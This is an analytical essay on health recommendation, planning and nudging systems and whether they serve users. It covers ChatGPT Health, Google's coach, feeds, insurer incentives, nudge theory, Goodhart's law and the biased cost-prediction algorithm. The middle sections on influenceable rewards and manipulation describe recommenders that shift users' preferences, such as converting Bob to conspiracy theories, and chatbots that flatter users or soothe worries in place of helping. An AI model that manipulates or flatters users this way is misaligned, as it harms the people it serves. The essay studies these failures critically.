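# Health planning, recommendation and nudging systems that use personal data: how to ensure they act in users' interests

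## What are these systems, and what do they do with personal data?

Health planning, recommendation and nudging systems are software that uses data about a person to suggest what they might do next, such as which treatment to raise with a doctor, which video to watch, or when to get up and walk. The data come from medical records, watches and other wearable sensors, and records of what people search for, click on and watch. Hospitals, insurers, technology companies and governments all run such systems. These operators have to tune their systems to something measurable, such as clicks, steps or cost, which rarely captures everything the user wants. They may also have aims of their own that differ from the user's.

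A hypothetical 58-year-old American with raised blood pressure wears a smartwatch that records her steps, sleep and heart rate. She has linked her hospital records to ChatGPT Health, the health section of OpenAI's chatbot. In the evenings she scrolls through a news and video feed that a company personalizes for her. Her insurer gives her points towards a lower premium for each day her watch records 8,000 steps. Products of all these kinds exist.

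### Planning, recommending, nudging

The 58-year-old's chatbot is a healthcare planning system that reads clinical data and suggests care. Her hospital probably runs others that she never sees. *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare* (Hesketh, 2021), a policy review from King's College London, lists software that reads scans, predicts which patients will miss appointments, works out staffing needs and personalises treatment. It also separates systems that communicate with patients directly from those whose output goes to a clinician first. Her chatbot communicates with her directly, so no doctor can reject a bad suggestion before she sees it.

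Her feed comes from a *recommender system*, software that ranks items for a user by a predicted score. Her screen has room for about five of the thousands of videos available. For each video, a model estimates the chance that she will click, or the minutes she will watch, and the software puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. Clicks, opens, time spent and return visits are usually called *engagement*. The feed can affect her health without access to her medical records. If she has been searching for blood pressure remedies, videos about them will probably score well, whether or not the remedies work.

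The watch's reminders and the insurer's points are both meant to get her moving. A reminder to stand up is a *nudge*, a prompt or arrangement of choices meant to steer behaviour without removing options or changing their price much. The insurer's points do change the price, so they are an *exercise incentive*, which means money, points or discounts given for recorded physical activity. A programme that repeatedly uses current data to determine whether and how to prompt someone is an *adaptive intervention*. Some are very large, such as Singapore's national nudging system.

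### The loop

All of these systems collect data, predict, choose a suggestion, observe the response and update. The watch's reminders show the steps most plainly.

At 5 p.m. the software has recorded that the user has taken 4,200 steps, the weather is dry and her calendar is empty until seven. Using data from previous weeks, it predicts how many steps she will take in the next half hour with a reminder (600, say) and without one (250). It chooses the option with the higher forecast, so it sends the reminder. She takes only 400 steps in that half hour, so the software slightly lowers its forecast for reminders on dry, free afternoons. It repeats the process the next day.

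Engineers call an algorithm that learns like this a *contextual bandit*. It estimates the reward r(x, a) of each action a, here "remind" or "stay silent", in each situation x. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes deliberately tries another so that it can compare them. If it reminded her every dry afternoon, it could not learn how far she walks on dry afternoons without a reminder, and the figure of 250 would be a guess. Researchers use the same idea in *micro-randomised trials*, which test whether prompts work by randomising them many times for the same person.

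The feed can complete the loop in seconds, with a click as the reward. The chatbot's loop is slower and less tidy, and updating mostly means adding to a file on her. New results arrive from the hospital, and, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), conversations about health can leave "memories" that shape later answers.

The system's behavior depends heavily on what the provider picks as the reward. Steps in the next half hour are a *proximal outcome*, a short-term response that the software can measure right away. Her blood pressure next year is a *distal outcome*, the later result that the reminders are meant to produce. Waiting a year for each result would make learning too slow, so the algorithm learns from the steps. They become a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the user values. For the feed, it is harder to say what the proxy stands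 in for. One candidate is her *considered preference*, what she would choose after reflection and with the relevant facts. Her clicks may not reflect it, since at 11 p.m. she may well click on a fourth video about strokes and wish the next morning that the feed had never offered it.

The loop may not produce anything worth knowing. In *The Narrative Machine* (Timmerman Report, 2026), David Shaywitz describes the wellness industry's plan as collecting data, analysing it with AI and delivering coaching that improves as the data grow. He has seen earlier versions disappoint. The Quantified Self movement, which began around 2007 with the slogan "self-knowledge through self-tracking", left its keenest members with a lot of data and little insight. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, concluded in 2016 that years of tracking had taught him nothing that wasn't obvious. Shaywitz himself tried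 the WHOOP fitness band at least twice and gave up each time.

Other users have had better experiences. One runner used to get a heart-rate variability score of 60 from a tracker and found it more stressful than helpful. He now gives his workout and sleep data to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and gets an explanation he can use in training. An engineer in India combined heart-rate data with a work calendar to find out which colleague was causing the stress, and Claude named one as the likely source. The good and bad cases are all anecdotes. The engineer's case also shows how easily a plausible explanation can go beyond what the data support, since a pulse that rises in meetings with one colleague may be a response to the deadline under discussion.

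### User, provider, payer

Three parties have a stake in what the software suggests. The *user*, here the 58-year-old, is the person whose data the system reads and who receives its suggestions. The *provider* is the organisation that builds or runs the system and decides what it optimises for. The *payer* is a third party, such as an advertiser, insurer or employer, that funds the system or gains from its suggestions.

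In her case, different parties pay for different products. Advertisers fund the feed. The insurer funds the points and gains if she stays well and claims less. She can use ChatGPT Health on a free plan or pay for a better model, and OpenAI says it does not use connected health data to target the advertising it sells. One organisation can also both build and fund a product, as when an insurer builds its own rewards app.

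This arrangement need not go wrong, since the insurer wants her to walk and, most days, so does she. But on a day when her knee hurts, their interests differ, and she still earns points only for steps. Some other relationships have a rule for such conflicts. A trustee, for instance, owes a *duty of loyalty*, which means putting another person's interests before one's own within the relationship. The companies behind her watch, chatbot and feed mostly work under contracts and privacy notices instead.

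### From answering to acting: the products of 2026

Health software can use a person's data to answer their questions, to prompt them when they haven't asked anything, or to act on their behalf. ChatGPT Health began the year by answering questions and has since started prompting users.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), as a dedicated space within the chatbot, and opened it to a limited group. More than 70% of these early testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so when OpenAI began the general release on 23 July, with *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it let the chatbot use connected health data in any conversation. The release covered logged-in US users aged 18 and over, including those on free plans, on the web, iPhones and iPads. They can connect their medical records and Apple Health, which gathers readings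 from watches and fitness apps. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*, the records come from hospitals that use the Epic or Oracle Health electronic record systems, and from One Medical and Function Health.

At that point the product mainly answered questions. The 58-year-old could ask how her latest blood test compared with the one before, or what to do about a missed workout. In OpenAI's illustration, the chatbot recommends a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner. OpenAI describes the product as support for medical care and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

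By early November OpenAI's help page also described "proactive updates", which the chatbot can send when new medical records sync or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. She might now hear about a test result from ChatGPT before her doctor calls. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports from OpenAI's release notes that on 19 November the company extended the product to Android phones, its desktop app and "dots", assistants that can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) confirmed the Android version five days later. The health features are still available only in the United States.

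ChatGPT's default permissions have also changed. In July it asked for permission by default before using connected records. Since September, new connections default to "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed the general settings. That option is two steps up the menu from "Always ask", so it presumably means fewer requests for permission. OpenAI also said in July that it would not train its foundation models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's general setting. Faisal reports that under a privacy notice revised in November, such conversations follow the user's training setting. Either the policy changed in those four months or one of the two accounts is wrong. To find out which terms apply, a user would have to read the current notice and know something about data-protection rules.

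Google Health, which began replacing the Fitbit app on 19 May 2026 according to Das Gupta, in *Google Health App Officially Replaces Fitbit App with Gemini AI Coaching*, included prompting from the start. Its main feature is the Health Coach, which runs on Google's Gemini models. In *A new era for your wellness*, Google promises "timely insights" on the opening screen and a weekly workout plan. Paying subscribers get adaptive training plans and an analysis of their medical records, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026).

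Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, describes what living with such a coach is like. Bhatia enjoyed the short summaries and notifications through the day, which saved the trouble of reading graphs. The coach could also compare sleep on workout days and rest days, which no graph had done (sleep was slightly better on rest days). Bhatia once asked whether it was fine to take magnesium and another supplement together before bed, and almost every evening afterwards the coach checked whether Bhatia was keeping to the routine. A colleague and several Reddit users had the same experience. In terms of the loop, the fault lies in the update step, which treated a single question as a habit, and in August the app offered no way to see or correct what it had stored. Bhatia started taking health questions to the ordinary Gemini chatbot instead. The mistake was minor here, but it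 would be more serious if it involved a blood pressure drug.

Apple has been prompting users the longest, with its watch reminding wearers since 2015 to stand and complete daily activity "rings". In September 2025 it added alerts for possible high blood pressure, which the watch infers from weeks of readings by its optical heart sensor. Apple Health also supplies data to other companies' systems. For example, WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices can pass data through it to ChatGPT.

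Dots go furthest towards acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI launched them in September and made them available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot can detect that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it and, with the user's approval, start a refund request. OpenAI's release notes of 13 November 2026 describe a wallet that lets a dot buy things after the user has reviewed the merchant, items and total and confirmed with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from 16 November, introduced agents that operate healthcare software for clinics.

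An *autonomous system* here means software that selects and delivers suggestions or actions without a person approving each one. The dot's purchase is not autonomous by this definition, but the search that led to it is. Nobody approves each video in the 58-year-old's feed or each reminder on her wrist, so both are fully autonomous. The most autonomous software in her day is also some of the oldest and most familiar. Hesketh wrote in 2021 that health services hardly used autonomous systems yet, and expected clinicians to treat AI as one input among many and full autonomy to be a long way off. That may still be true of hospitals, but consumer products now reach patients without going through a clinician.

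OpenAI said in July that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, roughly a quarter of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported two months later in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's search engine receives over a billion health questions a day, according to the company's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026). The number of people who have connected their medical records must be far smaller than the number who ask health questions, if only because ChatGPT offers that connection in a single country.

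### Two British research programmes

The question of how to ensure such systems act in users' interests comes from two British research programmes. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, put £33 million into one of them, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme, with a hub at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London. The hub calls a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation ensure good outcomes and limit harmful ones, which it says depends on factors including robustness, explainability, security and regulation. The definition does not specify whom the outcomes should be good for.

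*Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the University of Southampton, sets out more definite aims for the work Sebastian Stein leads there on a five-year fellowship from the same funder. The systems should put citizens at the centre instead of treating them as "passive providers of data", make decisions that maximise the benefit to citizens given their own preferences and constraints, use incentives to encourage "positive behaviour change", and let citizens audit decisions and modify how the system behaves. They should also resist people who try to exploit them at others' expense, so they are not meant to give each user whatever she asks for.

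In *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team (University of Southampton)*, submitted to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in May 2024, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein propose four principles for government use of AI: awareness of what citizens need and prefer, beneficence, sensitivity (fair and inclusive decisions) and auditability. Beneficence covers the good of both citizens and society, and one of their examples is health service software that improves patients' outcomes while minimising costs. These two aims often go together. A cheaper pill that controls the 58-year-old's blood pressure serves both her and the budget, but if it makes her dizzy, someone has to decide whether the software should put her or the budget first.

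## What does it mean to act in a user's interests?

Suppose it is 11 p.m. and a 58-year-old woman has just watched three videos about strokes. Her phone can offer her a fourth or suggest that she go to sleep. Which option is in her interests depends on how we define them, and there are at least four possible definitions: what she chooses in practice, what she says she wants, what she would choose on reflection, and what is good for her regardless of what she thinks.

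### Four answers at 11 p.m.

A few more facts about her help separate the four. When the feed offers a fourth video, she nearly always taps on it. In January, while setting up her watch, she entered a target bedtime of 10.30. She looks after her mother during the day, and when she thinks it over at the weekend, she decides that the late evening is her only hour to herself. She wants to keep it but would rather watch comedy than videos about strokes. Her doctor would tell her to sleep instead.

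If a user's interests are whatever she chooses to do, a feed should show her the stroke video she would tap on. There is a decent case for this view, since nobody has to guess at her motives and nobody at the company gets to overrule her. Clicks are also easy to collect, which probably explains their popularity more than these arguments do. But a tap records only a choice among the things on the screen at that moment, and fear of a stroke is enough to make her tap.

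If her interests are what she says she wants, the sleep prompt serves them but comes half an hour late. However, her answer may be incomplete, because the form where she entered her bedtime had no place to say she wanted an hour to herself.

On reflection, she would want a couple of comedy clips and then the prompt, rather than either option. Acting on this considered preference is probably closest to what most people mean by acting in someone's interests. The preference is hard to measure because she reflects at the weekend, away from her phone.

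If a user's interests are what is good for her, whatever she thinks, then going to sleep is in her interests even if she has weighed everything and prefers to stay up. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child is not mistaken about what it wants, since chocolate really is pleasant, but the parent overrules the wish anyway. Most people accept this from a parent, but an app that treats an adult the same way needs a much better justification, and it usually knows far less about its user than a parent knows about a child.

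A provider can therefore nearly always find some sense in which its product serves the user. The feed's owner can cite what she taps on, the watchmaker what she wrote on the form in January, and the insurer the health of her arteries. Often the choice of account makes no difference. If she has simply forgotten her blood pressure pill, for example, a reminder serves her interests on all four accounts.

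### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known attempt to pick one standard is in *Nudge* (2008), where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". By this standard, a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at the front should be able to justify it by the customers' judgment of what is good for them, rather than the manager's own.

Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden argued that they switch between two meanings of this phrase. On a narrow reading, the standard covers people who know that they have a self-control problem and want help with it. That makes sense, but Sugden doubts that there are many such people. On a broad reading, it covers anyone who would choose differently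 if they reasoned better, so someone else has to work out what they would choose.

Sugden's deeper worry is that there may be nothing to work out. With Infante and Lecouteux, he describes an experiment in which students who had just been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but nothing in the data shows which figure is the mistake. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The 58-year-old might likewise plan next Tuesday evening differently at 9 a.m. and at 11 p.m.

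*Nudge* suggests asking what people would decide if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on an imaginary customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give Joe all four and call him SuperReasoner. He now knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake is, but he may still have no overall ranking of the two, and no principle of reasoning forbids him to take the one in front. If so, perfect reasoning does not reveal Joe's true preference, because he has none. They argue that the idea of an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell has no basis in psychology, but they accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

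Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied by separating easy cases from hard ones. Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medication and sometimes forgets, so his doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits because he cannot bear the pictures on the packet. The standard is easy to apply to both of them, but harder to apply to Thomas, who has no settled view about a risky operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he would lose by refusing, and refuse it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead, and he will be equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that the standard does not settle which outcome is better, and that someone must look directly at Thomas's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. The standard still rules out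 some nudges, such as a cafeteria steering a customer towards salad she turns out to dislike.

Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said yes. In his rejoinder, Sugden pointed out that the question was very easy to say yes to, because it covered issues "large or small", and that it opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users gave gamblers a button to lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one in 900 each week, or nearly 6% over a year if nobody used the button twice. This is well below 70%, though a person can have a self-control problem and never press the button.

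Sugden's rejoinder about Thomas seems right. Thomas may be content when he agrees to the operation but, shortly before surgery, read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His contentment depends on the framing as much as his choice did, so a provider cannot defend a nudge merely by reporting that users were happy afterwards.

The objection is weaker in the 11 p.m. case. Suppose the user regrets watching the stroke videos at breakfast, still regrets it at the weekend, and knows that they keep her awake. We don't need to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her, because most of what she thinks already counts against the habit. A considered preference in this sense is a judgement that stays the same at different times and under different framings once she has the relevant facts. Sometimes a person has no such judgement. A chatbot explaining an operation to someone like Thomas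 should then present both framings and leave the choice to him, because whichever one it led with would otherwise determine what he chose.

### When the system changes what the user wants

So far we have considered cases where a user's wants vary from moment to moment but the system does not permanently change them. Many systems do change what users want. A feed can give someone a taste for alarming videos, and an exercise programme is meant to turn people who dislike running into people who miss it on rest days.

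*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalises the problem. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which software takes an action a in a situation s, moves to a new situation s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function is normally fixed, but the paper adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in state θ would put on that step. The software's action now affects both the next situation and the next θ. The same person can score the same action differently in different cognitive states, so we have to decide which state's scores count before we can say which behaviour is best.

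In one example, a feed can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates conspiracy theories and scores seeing them at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing them at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, and the feed runs for three days.

| Whose scores count | Conspiracy content every day | Left alone every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's earlier wants | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
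| Bob's wants on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's later wants | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 |

If the software scores each day by what Bob wants that day, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third day on, and the further ahead the software plans, the higher conversion scores. The rule seems fair because Bob is the one living through each day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

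Scoring everything by Bob's later wants is worse, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion, so even one day is enough to justify it. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this rule, since raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. The paper connects this to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In its health example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well, and she would then eat badly and feel fine about it.

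Going by the earlier wants protects Bob, but only because he started out hating conspiracy theories. Had he been a believer when the software first measured his wants, it would keep him believing and pull him back if he began to doubt. A therapy chatbot fixed to a patient's first preferences could encourage the patterns of thought that the patient came to change. Acting on earlier wants can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that pushes him to become one leaves him with a life he dislikes.

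Making the system plan less far ahead does not solve the problem either. It rules out slow persuasion, but clickbait is rewarded immediately and does its harm later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. The paper compares eight possible rules, and each either permits influence that looks wrong or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious rule lets the software act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as having no system at all, which in Bob's case means the software must leave him alone.

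The same numbers could describe morning runs instead of conspiracy theories. A woman hates her first run (−100), becomes a runner and loves every run after that (+100). Most people would call the programme a success, yet the cautious rule would forbid it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the numbers can make objectionable influence look desirable. These are toy cases without data from real users, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it does. The scores alone cannot distinguish coaching from corruption, so one also has to look at how the change came about.

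### When influence becomes manipulation

*Optimization of What?* (Sax, 2021) examines manipulation as the wrong way to change someone's behaviour, focusing on commercial health apps such as Headspace, MyFitnessPal and Fitbit. On this account, a manipulator intentionally uses another person for the manipulator's own ends. The manipulator either disregards that person's true interests or "encapsulates" them, which means looking after them only because doing so benefits the manipulator. The manipulator also targets an exploitable characteristic, such as a worry or a bias, and does not tell the person about it.

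All of these conditions have to hold at once. Almost any company deliberately uses its customers to pursue its own ends, so that condition alone is not enough. Sax admits that a strict reader could apply the definition even to a billboard. But an app can learn what works on a particular person and choose when to use it, while a billboard shows everyone the same message.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation must be hidden, because a person who knows about an influence can weigh it when making a decision. Sax disagrees, and imagines a former member of Headspace's data science department who knows every technique the app uses, yet an evening notification can still sway her at a weak moment. This seems right, and it matters for design because even if the stroke video carried an honest label reading "chosen because worried people tend to watch", the 58-year-old might well watch anyway.

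The evidence that real apps meet the definition is weaker than the argument. Companies keep their methods secret, so Sax turned to Headspace's job advertisements from 2018, which sought analysts to find "key levers" for growth, retention and revenue. Sax says the advertisements suggest, but do not prove, that the company ran its calm-looking meditation app to maximise engagement. MyFitnessPal's home screen was easier to inspect. A blog took up about 80% of it, and some posts were advertisements written to look like health advice. Maximum engagement is a bad target for a calorie counter, since the users who check it most may include people with eating disorders.

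The requirement of intention is hard to apply to software that learns. A contextual bandit may learn, without any engineer knowing, that anxious people click on stroke videos late at night. Sax proposes judging the whole environment rather than each message. A company that deliberately builds a system to find whatever keeps people watching has, in a broad sense, intended the result. This argument is convincing for a large company that studies its own data, but less so for a small developer who installed someone else's ranking tool.

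Sax also concedes that helping people and manipulating them require much the same tools. To encourage the user on days when she is likely to skip her walk, the watch has to predict those days, and a seller of diet plans could use the same predictions to decide when to approach her. Sax would therefore look mainly at what the provider optimises for. If it pursues engagement from everyone indiscriminately, manipulation becomes likely.

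Manipulation damages a person's *autonomy*, her ability to live by her own values. Health apps often claim to increase autonomy by giving users more information and control. Tiribelli (2023), in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, argues that a person also needs options that she finds meaningful and can endorse on reflection, and needs other people to recognise that she is capable of deciding. An app that recommends five meals a day to someone fasting for Ramadan gives her information and control, but not an option that fits her values. Users tend to ignore advice that doesn't fit them, and some older users find ways to fool the device.

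Tiribelli proposes that a health recommender should learn what a user values most and arrange other goals, such as walking 10,000 steps a day or going to bed at 11 p.m., around it. If the 58-year-old stays up late on Thursdays for a video call with her daughter, the watch should not suggest an earlier bedtime that night, but should suggest more sleep at other times in the week. It could also put her in touch with people who share both her health goals and her way of life. Tiribelli suggests using questionnaires and interviews to find out what users value. These have the same weakness as the January form, though a good interview would at least have asked the 58-year-old about her evenings.

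Tiribelli also says that these systems should not reshape a user's meaningful preferences to change her behaviour. Applied strictly, this rule would protect Bob, but it could also stop a programme from turning a contented non-runner into a runner. Limiting the rule to meaningful preferences probably avoids this problem, because not running is central to few people's lives, and someone who joined an exercise programme to change had already decided to give up that preference.

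### Benefit, loyalty and trust

Sax deliberately leaves aside whether the apps are good for people, and argues that if users do get healthier, it is as a "contingent by-product" of the pursuit of engagement. So we need to assess both whether a system benefits the user and whether it is loyal to her. A system can benefit her without being loyal, as when a pharmacist on commission sells her exactly the right drug, and a loyal adviser, such as a devoted friend, can still recommend a useless one.

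An adviser's loyalty matters even when the user benefits, for two reasons. First, a benefit that is only a by-product of the adviser's own interests lasts only while those interests coincide with hers. The insurer's points, for example, serve her only until her knee hurts. Second, she cannot check most suggestions herself. She can judge a comedy clip in thirty seconds, but she may never find out whether a different blood pressure drug would have suited her better, so she has to rely on the adviser's motives. Whether the law should require loyalty of software companies, as it does of trustees, is a separate question.

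A user also has to decide whom to rely on. Her trust in a system is easy to confuse with its trustworthiness, which is whether the system and the people who run it deserve her reliance. She can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. Headspace's soft colours and cheerful drawings make it easy to trust, and they would look the same whatever the company was optimising. Habit has a similar effect. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the same kind of app, describes how returning users gradually build up something of value in the app while the app gathers more information about them. This makes leaving harder, whether or not the app deserves their loyalty. A provider that sets out to raise trust can succeed without improving anything, and if its system is bad, users would be safer distrusting it.

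### Three tests

These distinctions can be boiled down to three tests for any suggestion that a system makes.

1. **Does the user gain, by her own considered preferences?** The fourth stroke video fails, because she regrets it at breakfast and at the weekend. Comedy followed by a sleep prompt passes. If the system may have changed her wants, both her earlier and her later judgements count, and where they conflict, as Bob's do, her approval afterwards is not enough. For someone like Thomas, with no settled preference, this test gives no answer and more depends on the other two.

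2. **Would the suggestion be the same if the provider's and payer's gain were removed?** Imagine that both earn the same amount whatever she does next. A feed that made no more money from another half hour of viewing would have little reason to prefer strokes to sleep. This is a test of loyalty, and a suggestion can fail it and still do her good. It is also hard to run from outside, because usually only the provider can see what its software would have done under a different objective.

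3. **Can the user see the influence and refuse it?** Seeing is not enough, as the former Headspace employee shows. The user needs a way to turn the influence off that works at 11 p.m. as well as at the weekend, and refusing must not cost her too much.

The insurer's points scheme can pass some of the tests and fail others. On an ordinary day it passes the first two, because the 58-year-old wants to walk and a doctor with no stake in her premium would also tell her to. On the day her knee hurts, it fails both. The influence is in plain view on either day, but refusing it means giving up points towards a lower premium. She is free to refuse if she can easily afford that, but if she can't, the scheme has more power over her than a nudge would.

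## How can a healthcare system end up pursuing something other than health?

Software can't directly measure health, or a user's interests under any of the four accounts, so a hospital's planning system relies on a proxy such as bills, diagnosis codes or test results. A patient's total bill is usually a fair guide to how ill they are, since sick people cost more to treat than healthy ones. But once software uses that total to allocate care, it tends to favour people whose bills are high for how ill they are.

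### Need plus error

Suppose a hospital has a nurse who can look after three of these six patients. The hospital cannot observe need directly, so it ranks the patients by a score based on last year's bills. Each score is the patient's true need plus an error.

| Patient | True need | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cara | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| Dev | 6 | −1 | 5 |
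| Ed | 5 | +5 | 10 |
| Fay | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The errors add up to zero, so the score is right on average. Ed's score is too high because he lives next to a clinic and sees a specialist about everything. Ana's score is too low because she can't get time off work to see anyone. The hospital picks Ed, Cara and Ben, so Ana, the sickest, gets nothing. The three it picks have an average score of 9 but an average need of 6.7, barely above the whole group's 6.5. Choosing by need would have given an average need of 8.

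If the nurse had time for only one patient, the hospital would choose Ed, who has a score of 10 but a below-average need of 5. The average error among the chosen patients is 0 if the hospital takes all six, 2.3 if it takes the top three, and 5 if it takes only the top one. These figures are invented, and with others the neediest patient might well come first. But patients reach the top of the list through high need, an error that raises their score, or both, so choosing by score selects for error as well as need.

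In symbols, M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the goal (here, need) and ξ is the error. If need and error are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a patient who scores m points above average has an expected need that is above average by

m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of need and error. If the two vary equally, the fraction is one half. A score 2 points above average then means 1 point of extra need and 1 of error, while a score 10 points above means 5 of each. Raising the bar still finds needier patients, but the gap between score and need widens.

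This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. How bad it gets depends on how common very large errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors weaken the link between M and G only very slowly as M rises. If the errors follow a power law, with occasional enormous ones, M can become negatively correlated with G, so that pushing the score higher makes things worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are independent of value and huge ones are vanishingly rare, selecting for ever higher scores still yields ever higher value, as long as value has no upper limit.

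It is a strong assumption that the errors in a proxy are independent of the goal, especially in hospital data. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and analyses a case where the errors tend to be largest when the goal is lowest. In that case, maximising the proxy drives the goal to zero. A medical equivalent would be a score meant to measure need for care that always ranks the worried well highest, because they see a doctor about everything.

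### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, describes a clear example of a health system with the wrong target. American hospitals and insurers were using commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gave people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely inspect these products, but the researchers had one algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical histories. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

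The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score. To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

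The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggest other explanations, such as transport, childcare, inflexible jobs, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate Black patients' need, as it did Ana's, and leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this.

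The team then trained three new versions on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each version scored highest.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
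| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these targets, and each version predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A buyer comparing products by accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference, especially because the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

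Doctors were supposed to be a check on the software, but they made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

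The researchers planned to help build the improvement into a future version of the product and hoped other manufacturers would follow. The study ends with those plans, so it doesn't show what software hospitals use today. The 84% comes from rescored data, not from a count of extra patients who got a nurse. To check its current software, a hospital would have to ask the vendor what the software predicts, then compare the scores with its own patients' illnesses, group by group.

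Predicting cost made some sense because the programme existed partly to save money. A cost forecast was close to the real goal for whoever paid the bills, but for patients it was a proxy for health.

### A chatbot before the appointment

The researchers could look up the 2019 algorithm's target, but a chatbot's leanings are harder to find because they come from training and company guidelines rather than one formula. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings by randomly assigning some patients a chatbot and tracking what their doctors did.

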